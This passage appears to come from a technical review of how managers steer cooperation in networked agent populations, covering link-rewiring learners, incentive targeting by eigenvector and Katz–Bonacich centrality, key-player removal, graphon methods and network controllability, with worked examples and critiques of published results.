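Each simulated agent starts as a cooperator or a defector at random. Games last 50 steps with 10 agents and 100 steps with 20 agents. After each step, each agent has a probability p of comparing itself with a neighbour. Chen and Heydari set p to 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged the results over 1,000 test games.

The hierarchical manager achieved higher welfare than both a manager that changed links at random and "Flat-RL", a standard Q-learner of similar size that chose among all the links directly. This held at every imitation probability and in both sizes of network. Flat-RL did slightly better than the random manager with 10 agents and about the same with 20.

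Flat-RL's failure is weak evidence that the two-step choice helps. Chen and Heydari describe Flat-RL as ordinary deep Q-learning, so it apparently also lacked the graph neural network, and the comparison cannot show how much each improvement contributed. McKee and colleagues' manager scored all 120 pairs of its 16 players at once and still learned a useful policy, although it trained for far longer.

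What the manager built with 20 agents depended on the speed of imitation:

- With no imitation, it produced a core–periphery network, with cooperators densely linked in the centre and defectors loosely attached.
- At p = 0.5, in an example game, 10 of the 13 cooperators were still cooperating at the end. The manager concentrated on cutting links between cooperators and defectors, and gave less priority to links between two defectors.
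- At p = 1, every cooperator in the example had become a defector by the middle of the game. The manager could only delete links, and over many games the networks ended with about two links per agent and a diameter of 8. (The diameter is the number of links separating the two agents who are furthest apart.) Chen and Heydari call these networks chain-like, though a pure chain of 20 agents would have a diameter of 19, so they must have had a fair number of branches.

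Chen and Heydari conclude in their abstract that the manager preserves cooperation when social learning is low. At p = 0 this is true by construction, because no agent can change its behaviour. The evidence therefore comes from p = 0.5, and the figure of 10 out of 13 is from a single game. They also ran no games without a manager, so it is hard to know how many cooperators would have remained anyway.

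Under the imitation rule as stated, very few cooperators should have remained. In a random starting network with 13 cooperators and 7 defectors, the average cooperator earns −17 and the average defector −9. In the first step, half of the cooperators look at a neighbour, and about 37% of those neighbours are defectors. Two to three cooperators would therefore compare themselves with a defector in that step alone, and in most cases the defector would have earned more. A loss of only three cooperators in 100 steps suggests either a lucky game or a simulation in which agents imitate more slowly than the description implies.

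### Welfare can rise while cooperation collapses

A more basic problem is that every link lowers the total welfare the manager is trying to raise, so deleting any link immediately increases it. Two cooperators each receive −0.5, and two defectors each receive −3. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator receives −4 and the defector 0. These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, since 0 > −0.5 > −3 > −4, but none is above zero.

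| Link between | Effect on total welfare | Effect if every payoff were 3 higher |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | −1 | +5 |
| A cooperator and a defector | −4 | +2 |
| Two defectors | −6 | 0 |

The last column describes the same dilemma with mutual defection worth zero, as in the donation game. In that case, the manager gains nothing by cutting links between defectors and immediately loses welfare by cutting any other link. With the published payoffs, only the ban on disconnecting the network stops the manager from maximising welfare by deleting every link.

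A starting network of 20 agents has 95 links on average, and a connected network needs only 19. The published payoffs imply the following welfare per agent, which shows how much deletion can achieve by itself.

| Behaviour of the 20 agents | Links | Welfare per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Half cooperate, at random | 95 | −17.8 |
| All defect | 95 | −28.5 |
| All defect | 19 | −5.7 |
| All cooperate | 95 | −4.75 |
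| All cooperate | 190 | −9.5 |

A population of defectors with as few links as possible is better off than a fully linked population of cooperators, and nearly as well off as cooperators in the starting network. At p = 1 the final networks had about two links per agent, close to the minimum average of 1.9. Welfare must therefore have risen from about −18 per agent at the start to around −6, even though cooperation disappeared.

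This changes the meaning of the main result. Chen and Heydari point out that only their manager left welfare higher at the end of a game than its average during the game, and they credit the manager with countering defection. Steady deletion would produce the same pattern even if it kept no one from defecting. The manager has 100 steps, enough for the roughly 76 deletions needed to go from 95 links to 19. By contrast, a manager that changes links at random adds about as many as it deletes, so the network stays near its original density.

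Comparing the manager with a simple rule would have been a harder test. For example, the rule could always delete the link with the worst combined payoff unless this would disconnect the network. Darvariu and colleagues compared their learner with a greedy rule, which picked whichever new link gave the largest immediate improvement, and with several rules of thumb from earlier research. Chen and Heydari did not compare their manager with a greedy rule, though it may well beat one at p = 0.5, where it gave up some immediate welfare to protect cooperators.

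Under this objective, the manager still has a reason to preserve cooperators, because with the same number of links, universal cooperation lowers welfare only a sixth as much as universal defection. But the published payoffs do not explain the dense core at p = 0. Chen and Heydari write that more connections to cooperators benefit social welfare, whereas under these payoffs each link between two cooperators lowers it by 1. If behaviour were fixed, the best network would join the cooperators by as few links as possible and attach each defector to one cooperator. The manager may have learned an imperfect policy, or the program may have calculated welfare in some other way, such as an average per link.

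A dense core makes more sense at p = 0.5. If a cooperator has nine cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour and picks one at random, it will look at the defector only one time in ten. The extra links reduce welfare slightly but slow the spread of defection.

The negative payoffs also affect who copies whom. Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, showed that if agents compare total payoffs, adding a constant β to every payoff raises each agent's total by β times its number of links. This makes no difference on a regular network, where all agents have the same number of links, but it can reverse the direction of imitation when some agents have more links than others.

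The cooperator with nine cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour earns 9 × (−0.5) − 4 = −8.5. If the defecting neighbour has one other link, to another defector, it earns 0 − 3 = −3. A cooperator that compares the two totals will become a defector. If 3 is added to every payoff, the cooperator earns 21.5 and the defector earns 3, so the defector would switch instead. Adding the constant therefore changes whether defectors at the edge of a core of cooperators endanger the cooperators or are converted by them.

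When payoffs are negative, having many links makes an agent look unsuccessful. Cutting a link between two defectors raises total welfare by 6, but it also raises each defector's payoff by 3, which makes both more likely to be copied. Chen and Heydari say the manager gave these links less priority at p = 0.5 because defection spreads through links between cooperators and defectors. The increase in the defectors' payoffs may be another reason.

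Luthi and colleagues propose measuring payoffs relative to the minimum a player can guarantee itself, so that adding the same amount to every payoff makes no difference. In Chen and Heydari's game that minimum is −3, which a player can secure by defecting. Chen and Heydari say they chose these payoffs only as an illustration and their method can adapt to others. Rerunning the experiment with 3 added to each payoff would be an easy way to find out how much of the manager's success came from cooperation.

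### One link change against twenty imitators

Every agent in the example ended up defecting at p = 1, so the collapse does not depend on how welfare is measured. Why did the manager fail at p = 1 after apparently succeeding at p = 0.5?

Between one link change and the next, all 20 agents look at a neighbour if p = 1, and about ten do if p = 0.5. If half of the agents start as cooperators, around 50 of the initial links join a cooperator to a defector, and the manager needs about 50 steps to cut them all. But a cooperator that looks at a random neighbour in every step will probably compare itself with a defector within the first two or three steps.

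Models without a manager also suggest that the speed of link changes relative to behavioural change matters. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, varied this ratio, W, in simulations of 1,000 agents who imitated one another and redirected links away from defectors. With a benefit of twice the cost and an average of 30 neighbours, cooperators died out when W was low and wiped out the defectors when it was above about 4. The critical value rose with the number of neighbours, because there were more links to redirect. Agents replaced each dropped link with a link to one of the former neighbour's neighbours, so the improvement could not have come from reducing the number of links.

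Chen and Heydari's manager makes one change for every 10 or 20 comparisons. This is far below a W of 4, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the manager can choose the most useful link in the whole network, while Santos and colleagues' agents know only their own neighbours. As in Santos and colleagues' model, more changes per comparison probably favour cooperation. A manager who can make K changes per step in a population of N agents makes K/(Np) changes per comparison, so its influence shrinks when imitation speeds up or the population grows.

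Doubling K at p = 1 would restore the ratio the manager had at p = 0.5. The method allows this because the second learner can make its K best changes instead of only the best one, though K was 1 in every experiment. All K changes would involve the same node, so a manager with K = 5 could nearly isolate one well-placed defector but could not act in two parts of the network at once.

The abstracts of both the 2024 version and Chen and Heydari's journal version say that the study underscores the importance of the manager's level of authority in preventing collapse or rebellion by the agents. In the simulations, one change per step was not enough for this manager when all the agents could imitate at every step. But the collapse could also have come from a poor policy, so the simulations do not show that more authority would have prevented it. If defection takes over in the first few steps, even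 several changes per step might be too few.

Chen and Heydari's warning that people may resist excessive authority is reasonable, but it comes from their discussion of real organisations. They did not test it in their simulations, where agents cannot refuse a change, leave the network or respond in any other way to being managed.

Slowing imitation would be an alternative to letting the manager make more changes. In Chen and Heydari's model, a link determines both who plays with whom and who can copy whom. Separating these two roles would let a manager hide a successful defector from its neighbours without changing who plays with whom. Chen and Heydari suggest training a second manager to recommend whom agents should observe, and perhaps varying p during the game. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) tests a related kind of control on ten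 identical AI agents. Its manager chooses which agents can see which others' past actions, up to a maximum number of links, and these links stay fixed for the rest of a 20-round game.

### When the agents learn to rewire themselves

In *Q-Learning—Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks*, Weng and Lee (2025) let agents choose their own links, without a manager. Each agent uses one Q-learning process to decide how to act and another to decide whether to keep a link. It learns separately about each neighbour, so it can cooperate with one and defect against another. At fixed intervals, an agent that has cooperated with a defecting neighbour can drop that neighbour, and it decides based on the total payoff from the link since the last opportunity. If it drops the neighbour, it links to an agent with similar habits, so an agent that mostly cooperates looks for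 other cooperators.

These simulations had between 10,000 and 100,000 agents with four neighbours each on average. The payoffs form a donation game in which the cost is D and the benefit is 1 + D, with D between 0 and 0.3. Mutual defection gives both players zero, so a population of defectors could not have raised its welfare by cutting links.

Unlike Chen and Heydari, Weng and Lee varied how often links could change. When agents could rewire every round, more than 90% of actions were cooperative for most values of D up to about 0.18. When they could rewire only every 100 rounds, cooperation fell sharply, particularly for D above 0.15. At intervals of 10,000 rounds, it partly recovered if D was low. Weng and Lee suggest that agents with so few opportunities have time to learn which relationships are worth keeping. However, they describe this slowest setting inconsistently, writing that cooperation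 stayed low for most values of D but also that it ended up high at every interval for D between 0.12 and 0.17.

The finding that frequent rewiring helps agrees with Santos and colleagues' result, but the dilemma was much milder. The benefit of cooperating is 6.6 times the cost at D = 0.18 and 4.3 times the cost at D = 0.3, and both ratios exceed the average number of neighbours. The experiments with people mostly used a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2.

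Learning was not always necessary either. In one comparison at D = 0.18, cooperation was nearly complete when agents could, every round, cut links with a fixed probability of 0.1 and then look for a cooperator. This simple rule lost its advantage as opportunities to change links became rarer, while agents that learned when to cut, and then also looked for a cooperator, kept cooperation above 80% at every interval. It is unclear exactly what these agents learned. Weng and Lee print a table of Q-values as representative of cooperative conditions, but an agent following it would defect in every situation and would be most inclined to drop a neighbour after mutual cooperation.

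In large populations, self-directed rewiring has an advantage over a manager limited to one change per step, because the number of link changes agents can make grows with the number of agents. But Weng and Lee's agents need information that real ones may lack. To replace a link to a defector with a link to a cooperator, an agent has to know how strangers behave, and it may have to learn this from someone who can see the whole network.

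## Choosing whose incentives to change

A manager can leave every link unchanged and still alter how much particular agents gain from making an effort. For example, a government might subsidise research at a few firms in the hope that their partners will do more research too. If its budget is limited, it has to choose which firms to subsidise.

Economists usually study this question with agents that choose the effort with the highest payoff, given what their neighbours are doing, rather than imitating others. In *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2020) solved the manager's problem for a broad class of such games.

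### Efforts that depend on neighbours' efforts

Each agent i chooses an effort aᵢ, which can be any number rather than a choice between two actions. In the basic version its payoff is

Uᵢ = aᵢ(bᵢ + β Σⱼ gᵢⱼaⱼ) − ½aᵢ².

Here gᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between i and j, so the sum is the total effort of i's neighbours, weighted by link strength. The agent's own incentive, bᵢ, is what a unit of effort would return if nobody else made any. (It is unrelated to the benefit b in the donation game.) The number β measures how much a neighbour's effort changes that return, and the last term is the cost of effort.

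The payoff is highest when

aᵢ = bᵢ + β Σⱼ gᵢⱼaⱼ.

If β is positive, efforts are strategic complements: a neighbour's effort raises the agent's own incentive. For example, students may study more when their friends do. If β is negative, efforts are strategic substitutes, and a neighbour's effort lowers the incentive. For example, people have less reason to collect information when they can use what their neighbours have collected.

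In equilibrium every agent is making its best response to all the others. If G is the matrix of link strengths and I is the identity matrix, the equations for all the agents combine into a* = b + βGa*, so

a* = (I − βG)⁻¹b.

Galeotti and colleagues assume that β is small enough for the agents' reactions to one another to die out, so there is exactly one equilibrium, and it is stable.

The manager first changes the incentives from their initial values b̂ to new values b, subject to the budget Σᵢ(bᵢ − b̂ᵢ)² ≤ C, and the agents then choose their efforts. The manager aims to maximize welfare, the agents' total payoff. Each agent's equilibrium payoff is ½aᵢ², so welfare is half the sum of the squared efforts.

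The budget counts the square of each change, so doubling the change to one agent's incentive quadruples its cost. This encourages the manager to spread its spending across agents. Galeotti and colleagues describe a setting where such costs arise naturally, in which each node is a large group of people who either act or do not. People who are almost indifferent are the cheapest to persuade, and each further person needs a larger payment, so the total cost rises with the square of the number persuaded. The manager must know how close each person is to changing their mind.

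### Patterns that the network amplifies

Raising one agent's incentive affects its neighbours, their neighbours, and eventually the first agent again. These effects are much easier to follow for certain patterns of intervention.

Suppose the manager adds uᵢ to each agent's incentive, and the pattern u has the property that the sum of u over any agent's neighbours is λ times the agent's own u. Such a pattern is an eigenvector of the network, and λ is its eigenvalue. At first each agent raises its effort by uᵢ. Its neighbours' efforts have then changed by λuᵢ in total, so it adjusts its own by a further βλuᵢ. The next adjustment is (βλ)²uᵢ, and so on. The total is

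uᵢ(1 + βλ + (βλ)² + …) = uᵢ / (1 − βλ).

The network therefore multiplies the pattern by 1/(1 − βλ) and leaves its shape unchanged. When links work equally in both directions, a network of n agents has n such patterns. Every possible intervention is a sum of these patterns, and the network amplifies each one separately.

The leading eigenvector, which has the largest eigenvalue, has entries of the same sign if the network is connected. An agent's entry, called its eigenvector centrality, is large if its neighbours' entries are large. The last eigenvector, which has the most negative eigenvalue, tends to give neighbours opposite signs. With complements, the network amplifies the leading eigenvector most, because when all agents are encouraged, they encourage one another further. With substitutes, β and the last eigenvalue are both negative, so their product is positive and the network amplifies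 the last eigenvector most. Raising one agent's effort discourages its neighbour, and the neighbour's lower effort encourages the first agent further. Encouraging both would waste money, because each one's effort would reduce the other's.

### The best plan, and when the network alone decides it

The main theorem says how much of each pattern to use. Let xₖ be the proportion by which the manager changes the amount of pattern k already present in the initial incentives, and let αₖ = 1/(1 − βλₖ)², the square of the amplification factor. Spending a little more on pattern k brings a return proportional to ½αₖ(1 + xₖ), at a cost proportional to μxₖ, where μ is the welfare gained from the last unit of budget. The best plan makes the two equal, which gives

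xₖ = ½αₖ / (μ − ½αₖ).

With complements, the manager therefore changes incentives proportionally most along the leading eigenvector, and progressively less along eigenvectors with lower eigenvalues. With substitutes, this order is reversed.

If the budget is small, μ is very large and the changes are roughly proportional to αₖ. The initial incentives still matter a lot, since each change is measured as a proportion of its initial value. As the budget grows, μ falls towards ½αₖ for the most amplified pattern. That pattern's xₖ then grows without limit while the others level off, and eventually almost all the money goes into that one eigenvector. The manager then needs to know only the network and the sign of β to choose the shape of the intervention. If all the initial incentives are zero, this is true at any budget.

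How large the budget must be depends on the gap between the two most amplified patterns. For complements, Galeotti and colleagues prove that using the leading eigenvector alone comes within a fraction ε of the best possible welfare if

C > (2‖b̂‖²/ε) × (α₂/(α₁ − α₂))²,

where ‖b̂‖² is the sum of the squared initial incentives. A network of two tight communities with few links between them has a small gap. Encouraging one community and discouraging the other produces almost as much amplification as encouraging both, so the initial differences between the communities continue to influence the best plan until the budget is large.

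For substitutes, the relevant gap is between the two lowest eigenvalues. Galeotti and colleagues compare two networks that look almost the same. In the first, the agents divide perfectly into two sets with links only between the sets, and the two lowest eigenvalues are −3 and −1.64. In the second, no perfect division exists, and they are −2.62 and −2.30. At β = −0.1 and with the same initial incentives, the minimum budget for the guarantee is about 23 times larger in the second network. A manager with an imperfect map of the links could easily mistake one network for the other.

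### A line of three agents

A simple example is a line of three agents with links of strength 1, initial incentives of zero and a budget of 1. The eigenvalues are √2, 0 and −√2. The leading eigenvector is (0.50, 0.71, 0.50), so half of the budget goes to the centre and a quarter to each end. At β = 0.3, this eigenvector's amplification factor is 1/(1 − 0.3 × 1.414) = 1.737, and welfare is ½ × 1.737² = 1.51.

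| Plan | Incentives added (end, centre, end) | Welfare at β = 0.3 | Welfare at β = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading eigenvector | 0.50, 0.71, 0.50 | 1.51 | 0.25 |
| Last eigenvector | 0.50, −0.71, 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.51 |
| Equal split | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | 1.47 | 0.28 |
| Centre only | 0, 1, 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Without any links, every plan that spent the whole budget would yield 0.50. With complements, an equal split does nearly as well as the best plan, so knowing the exact network improves the result by only about 2% here. The gain is larger when some agents have many more links than others. At β = 0.3, in a star with one centre and nine outer agents, a plan that follows the leading eigenvector yields 50 and an equal split yields 40.

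The result for the centre also depends on the quadratic budget. If a budget of 1 instead bought a total change of 1, however the manager divided it, an equal split would give each agent a third and produce welfare of 0.49, while targeting the centre alone would still produce 0.88. Galeotti and colleagues show that with linear costs the best plan always targets a single agent. Whether to spread the money or concentrate it therefore depends largely on how the cost of changing an agent's incentives rises with the size of the change, and the manager should find this out before studying the network.

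With substitutes, the equal split gives lower welfare than having no links at all, because the agents discourage one another. Using the last eigenvector gives welfare of 1.51, as before, but the centre's effort in that equilibrium is −1.23. Negative effort may make sense for some activities, but not for studying. If efforts cannot fall below zero and initial incentives are zero, welfare in this example cannot exceed 0.50, because with substitutes no agent does more than its own incentive would lead it to do alone. The manager can reach 0.50 by encouraging only the two ends or only the centre. Treating neighbours differently is therefore still better than the equal split, but most of the gain calculated with negative effort is lost.

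The problem is smaller when agents start with positive incentives and the budget is modest, because the manager can then lower an agent's incentive without making its effort negative. For example, if each agent starts with an incentive of 1, β is −0.3 and the budget is 0.1, the best plan raises each end agent's incentive by 0.21 and lowers the centre agent's by 0.09.

| | Total effort | Welfare |
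|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| Equal increase for all three | 2.60 | 1.19 |
| Best plan for welfare | 2.51 | 1.34 |

All efforts stay positive, but the best plan produces less total effort than the equal increase because welfare is a sum of squared efforts, which is larger when efforts are more unequal as well as when they are higher. A manager that wants people to contribute as much as possible should not use this plan.

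If the goal is total effort and the budget is quadratic, the right weights are the agents' Katz–Bonacich centralities, given by (I − βG)⁻¹ applied to a list of ones. An agent's centrality counts all the routes that start at that agent, including those that revisit an agent, and multiplies each route's weight by β for every link. In the line at β = 0.3, the centrality is 1.95 for the centre and 1.59 for each end, a more even division than the leading eigenvector's. The two measures become proportional as βλ₁ approaches 1 and long routes count almost as much as short ones.

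### The agent whose removal matters most

Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006) had already shown, in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted: The Key Player*, that if all agents have the same initial incentive, each agent's equilibrium effort is proportional to its Katz–Bonacich centrality. Their manager removes one agent rather than adjusting incentives, and the key player is the agent whose removal reduces total effort most. A police force faces this problem when it chooses which member of a criminal network to arrest.

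Removing an agent eliminates its own effort and also every route that passes through it, so the remaining agents do less too. If mᵢᵢ is the weighted count of routes that start and end at agent i, including the route of length zero, the total loss is proportional to

(centrality of i)² / mᵢᵢ.

Ballester and colleagues call this intercentrality. Dividing by mᵢᵢ avoids counting routes repeatedly when they return to the same agent.

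The key player need not be the agent that makes the most effort. In one example, a bridging agent connects two groups of five, and the members of each group are all linked to one another. The bridging agent has four links, two into each group. The four agents it links to, called connectors, have five links each.

| | Centrality, β = 0.1 | Loss if removed | Centrality, β = 0.2 | Loss if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
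| Bridge | 1.75 | 2.92 | 8.33 | 41.67 |
| Each connector | 1.88 | 3.28 | 9.17 | 40.33 |
| Each other agent | 1.72 | 2.79 | 7.78 | 32.67 |

At β = 0.1, most of the influence is between direct neighbours, and a connector is the key player. At β = 0.2, longer routes matter more, and removing the bridge cuts total effort from 91.7 to 50.0, even though each connector works harder than the bridge.

Picking key players one at a time can miss the best set to remove. At β = 0.2, the bridge is the best single agent to remove, and a connector is the best to remove next. Removing both lowers total effort to 35, but removing one connector from each group lowers it to about 24. Someone choosing several targets therefore has to compare whole sets of agents, and the number of possible sets grows quickly.

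The line of three agents shows that finding the key player is very different from deciding whom to encourage. With incentives of 1 and β = 0.3, total effort is 5.12. It falls to 2.00 without the centre and to 2.86 without one of the ends, so the centre is the key player. Yet a manager that spent its whole quadratic budget on the centre would get only 58% of the available welfare. The centre is valuable partly because it passes on the effects of the other two agents' efforts, and it has little to pass on if the manager encourages nobody else. Intercentrality is more useful for identifying whose departure would do the most harm, so a manager trying to sustain cooperation might use it to choose which members to persuade to stay.

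Ballester and colleagues also consider a manager that fixes one agent's effort at a chosen level and lets everyone else respond. Removing the agent is the special case in which that level is zero.

### Which cooperation problems fit

These models are not useful for the donation game. Cooperating costs an agent with k neighbours ck whatever the neighbours do, so β is zero and every amplification factor is 1. Agents that calculate their payoffs will all defect unless someone pays them to cooperate. Paying an agent ck to cooperate gives its neighbours benefits of bk, so each unit of money buys b/c units of benefit wherever the agent is in the network, and the manager has no reason to prefer one position to another. Position does matter when agents imitate each other, because neighbours may copy a paid cooperator.

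Joint projects with complementary efforts fit much better. Galeotti and colleagues mention research collaboration among firms and effort in education. Each agent does too little because it ignores the benefit to its neighbours, but it wants to do more when they do more. A subsidy to one agent therefore also raises its neighbours' efforts, without the manager paying for the increase. Conditional cooperators may behave similarly. The equation for their efforts could then hold even if the payoffs do not, but half the sum of squared efforts would no longer measure their welfare, so a manager would need a different objective.

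Free-riding appears most directly in the example of a local public good. Each person wants an amount τ of information and can collect it or get some from neighbours, so efforts are substitutes. Equilibrium welfare is minus the sum of the squared efforts, so the manager wants people to make less effort and gives them information directly. With a large enough budget, it gives everyone the full amount and nobody has to collect anything. With a smaller budget, the last eigenvector still receives the largest proportional change, but the manager reduces that pattern instead of adding to it. In this problem, the manager therefore should not increase the differences between neighbours, even though efforts are substitutes.

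When an adolescent smokes, friends have more incentive to smoke and also suffer harm that does not depend on what they do themselves. Welfare in such cases includes total effort as well as squared effort. Galeotti and colleagues extend their method to these cases by also assuming that every agent's links have the same total strength.

The models also cannot describe collapse, because they assume a single stable equilibrium. If a manager in these models lowers incentives and later restores them, efforts return to where they started. But in a population of imitators, cooperation that has disappeared does not come back by itself. The models can help a manager raise cooperation in a healthy population, but they cannot show how close that population is to losing it altogether.

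The results so far assume that links are fixed, although in practice firms choose their research partners and students choose their friends. Dasaratha and Shah (2026), in *Network Interventions: Targeting Agents or Targeting Links?*, let agents choose their efforts and the strength of their links at the same time, with complementary efforts. The manager has a single budget for subsidising either. The best policy does not subsidise a link that would benefit the two agents, or at least not harm them, even if neither made any effort. Subsidising effort is cheaper, because agents who work harder strengthen their links without further payment. If the link is unpleasant or inconvenient in itself, agents may invest too little in it, and the manager may need to pay for it directly. For example, the manager should not pay students who already get on well to study together, but might pay students who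 would otherwise never meet.

This result depends on agents anticipating how links will affect their returns, but hardly on whether effort or links cost them more. When agents form links without considering the later game, Dasaratha and Shah find that the best policy can be to spend all the money on links instead, if agents value links enough for their own sake. A manager would therefore have to know how far ahead its agents look before choosing between rewiring and rewards.

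### Very large networks

The number of steps needed to find the equilibrium can grow with the cube of the number of agents, which is impractical for a network of millions. The manager may also see only part of the network, or may have to ask agents who have reasons to answer falsely, as in *Network Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (2026). Recent work handles large networks by replacing the network with a graphon, a function W(x, y) that gives the strength or probability of a link between agents at positions x and y, each between 0 and 1. A position might represent age or wealth. The manager computes a plan for the graphon and applies it to the actual agents according to their positions.

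In *Low-Rank Graphon Estimation*, Klopp and Noskov (2025) study how much welfare a manager loses if it has to estimate the graphon from one observed network. For complementary efforts, they prove that the loss is at most proportional to the estimation error, measured by the largest effect the error can have on any pattern of efforts. If initial incentives are zero and there is a clear gap between the two largest eigenvalues, the bound improves to the squared estimation error divided by the gap. The same gap determines how soon the leading eigenvector dominates the best plan. When the gap is small, a slight error can make the manager choose the wrong pattern.

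The guarantee is weakest when peer effects are strong, because the bound on the loss grows with the cube of 1/(1 − βλ₁), while the welfare from the best plan grows only with the square. Errors can therefore reduce the gains by a larger share in networks that amplify peer effects most.

To save computation, Klopp and Noskov keep only the strongest patterns in the observed network and discard the rest as noise. If they keep r patterns, the manager's problem reduces to one with two unknowns and a constraint whose size depends on r rather than on the number of agents. They tested this on simulated networks of up to 980 agents in four communities. Keeping four patterns from the observed network led to better plans than using the true graphon. This makes sense because the plan is for the links that formed, and the graphon gives only their probabilities.

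A manager can also study a small network and apply the results to a larger one of the same kind. Klopp and Noskov tried this with a network of 10,000 agents and samples of 100 to 1,500. For networks made up of communities, the error in the estimated graphon falls only roughly with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many agents. They prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

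*Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions* (Neuman and Tuschmann, 2025) extends the theory to agents who act over a period of time and face random events. It proves that a best plan exists for the graphon, and that the plan is unique under slightly stronger conditions. A plan computed for the graphon also comes close to the best one for a large finite network. With payoffs like those of Galeotti and colleagues, the manager multiplies each pattern in the initial incentives by a factor that stays the same over time and whatever random events occur. The manager commits to its intervention before the agents start to act, unlike the managers that choose links, which adjust their plans after every round based on what the agents do.

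Both sets of results for networks sampled from a graphon require the average number of neighbours to grow at least about as fast as the logarithm of the population. A network of 100,000 agents with four neighbours each, like the largest in Weng and Lee's simulations, would probably be too sparse for these guarantees to be of much use.

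## Placing controlled agents inside the network

A manager can also set the behaviour of a few agents directly and let everyone else respond. It may take control of existing members or add programs that play as members. It must decide how many agents to control, what rule they should follow and where in the network to put them.

### How many nodes can steer all the others

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems, gives one answer to the question of number. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, applied it to networks with one-way links. Each node has a state, which is a number that changes over time according to

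dx/dt = Ax + Bu.

Here x lists the states of all the nodes, A contains the strengths of the links, u contains the manager's signals, and B specifies which nodes receive them. The system is controllable if the manager can move it from any initial state to any final state in finite time. Driver nodes are the nodes that need their own signals.

Testing directly whether a network is controllable requires the strength of every link, which the manager seldom knows. Testing for structural controllability requires only a map of the links, because a network that is controllable for one set of strengths is controllable for almost all sets. Liu and colleagues proved that the smallest number of drivers depends on the maximum matching, the largest set of links in which no two share a start node or an end node. With N nodes and M links in the matching, the manager needs N − M drivers, or one driver if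 M equals N.

In a directed chain of four nodes, all three links belong to the matching, so one driver at the start is enough. If a hub points to three leaves, the matching can include only one of the three links because they all start at the hub. The manager then needs three drivers, the hub and any two leaves. A signal sent through the hub reaches every leaf at once and differs only in strength from leaf to leaf, so the manager cannot use it to set the leaves independently.

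Trying every possible set of drivers in a network of N nodes would take almost 2^N tests. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) describes a much faster method. It lists every node twice, once as a sender and once as a receiver, and pairs senders with receivers using an algorithm that can also match job applicants to openings.

The number of drivers needed varies widely across real networks. Liu and colleagues found that gene regulation networks need separate signals for about 80% of their nodes. A network of mobile phone users needed them for 20%, and a network of 77 people at a manufacturing company needed only one driver. The number depended mainly on how many links each node had. Sparse networks with very unequal numbers of links per node needed the most drivers, and the drivers tended not to be hubs.

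### Why control is not yet cooperation

A manager that wants cooperation only has to reach the one pattern in which every agent cooperates. Full control is more than it needs, because that includes the ability to make one leaf cooperate while the other two defect. If the leaves always copied the hub, controlling the hub would be enough.

In another respect, full control is not enough, because the equation contains no payoffs. It assumes that the influences of a node's neighbours add up, but an imitating agent may ignore a neighbour that earns less. It also lets the manager's signals take any value, while an embedded agent in the donation game can only cooperate or defect.

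Bloembergen, Ranjbar-Sahraei and colleagues (2014), in *Influencing Social Networks*, added payoffs to the control problem. Each agent's level of cooperation, between 0 and 1, moves towards its neighbours' levels, and moves faster towards those of neighbours that earn more. They proved that controlling any one agent can bring the whole network to full cooperation. In examples with 50 agents, this took about 600 units of time in a scale-free network, where a few hubs have a large share of the links, and about 2,500 in a network where links were spread more evenly.

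The proof depends on agents moving at least slightly towards every neighbour, even one that earns less. Because the controlled agent always cooperates fully, all the others eventually do too. If agents copied only neighbours that earned more, none would copy a lone cooperator among defectors, because it would earn less than any of its neighbours.

Controlling one agent is also unlikely to be enough when people want to match what most of their neighbours do. *Controlling network coordination games* (2019) describes an algorithm that searches for the fewest players a manager must control to move such a population from one equilibrium to another. In simulations on random networks, that number grew in proportion to the size of the network.

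### Embedded agents that change their neighbours' payoffs

Fu and colleagues studied embedded agents in the donation game. Each position in the network holds an embedded agent with probability s, and ordinary agents occupy the rest. The ordinary agents copy one another by death–birth updating, the rule used to derive the condition b/c > k. They never copy the embedded agents, which affect them only through payoffs.

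Embedded agents come in two main types. A neutral agent neither gives nor receives anything, so a link to it is worth zero. A tit-for-tat-like agent treats each neighbour as that neighbour treats others, so a cooperator earns b − c from the link and a defector earns nothing.

The outcome is λ, the long-run share of cooperators among ordinary agents. Spontaneous changes of behaviour are so rare in the theory that the population is nearly always either all cooperators or all defectors, and λ is effectively the proportion of time it spends cooperating. It equals ρ_C/(ρ_C + ρ_D), where ρ_C is the chance that a single cooperator's behaviour takes over a population of defectors and ρ_D is the chance of the reverse. If payoffs had no influence, λ would be one half. Where the network alone is not enough, λ exceeds one half if

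s > (kc/b − 1) / ((c/b)(k − 1)) for neutral agents, and

s > (kc/b − 1) / (k − 1) for tit-for-tat-like agents.

With four neighbours and a cost of half the benefit, the thresholds are two thirds for neutral agents and one third for tit-for-tat-like agents. The manager would therefore need two neutral agents for every ordinary agent, or one tit-for-tat-like agent for every two ordinary agents.

The formulas are easier to understand when rearranged:

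b > c[1 + (k − 1)(1 − s)] for neutral agents, and

b[1 + (k − 1)s] > ck for tit-for-tat-like agents.

Under the original rule, a cooperator competing to be copied has one more cooperating neighbour than its rival but gives up some payoff to help each of its k neighbours. One of those neighbours is the ordinary agent doing the copying, and a share s of the other k − 1 are embedded agents. Neutral agents reduce the number of neighbours the cooperator has to help, just as missing links would. Tit-for-tat-like agents don't change how much payoff it gives up, but they give it extra benefits that a defector does not receive.

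For b = 0.10, c = 0.05 and five neighbours, the cooperator fell short by 0.15. Tit-for-tat-like agents close this gap at a share of 37.5%. On average, 1.5 of the cooperator's other four neighbours are then embedded agents, and each gives it 0.10. Neutral agents close the gap at 75%, when the cooperator avoids losing 0.05 on each of three neighbours. The calculation leaves out what the tit-for-tat-like agents spend on helping cooperators, which the manager would presumably have to fund.

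### Why cooperation peaks and then falls

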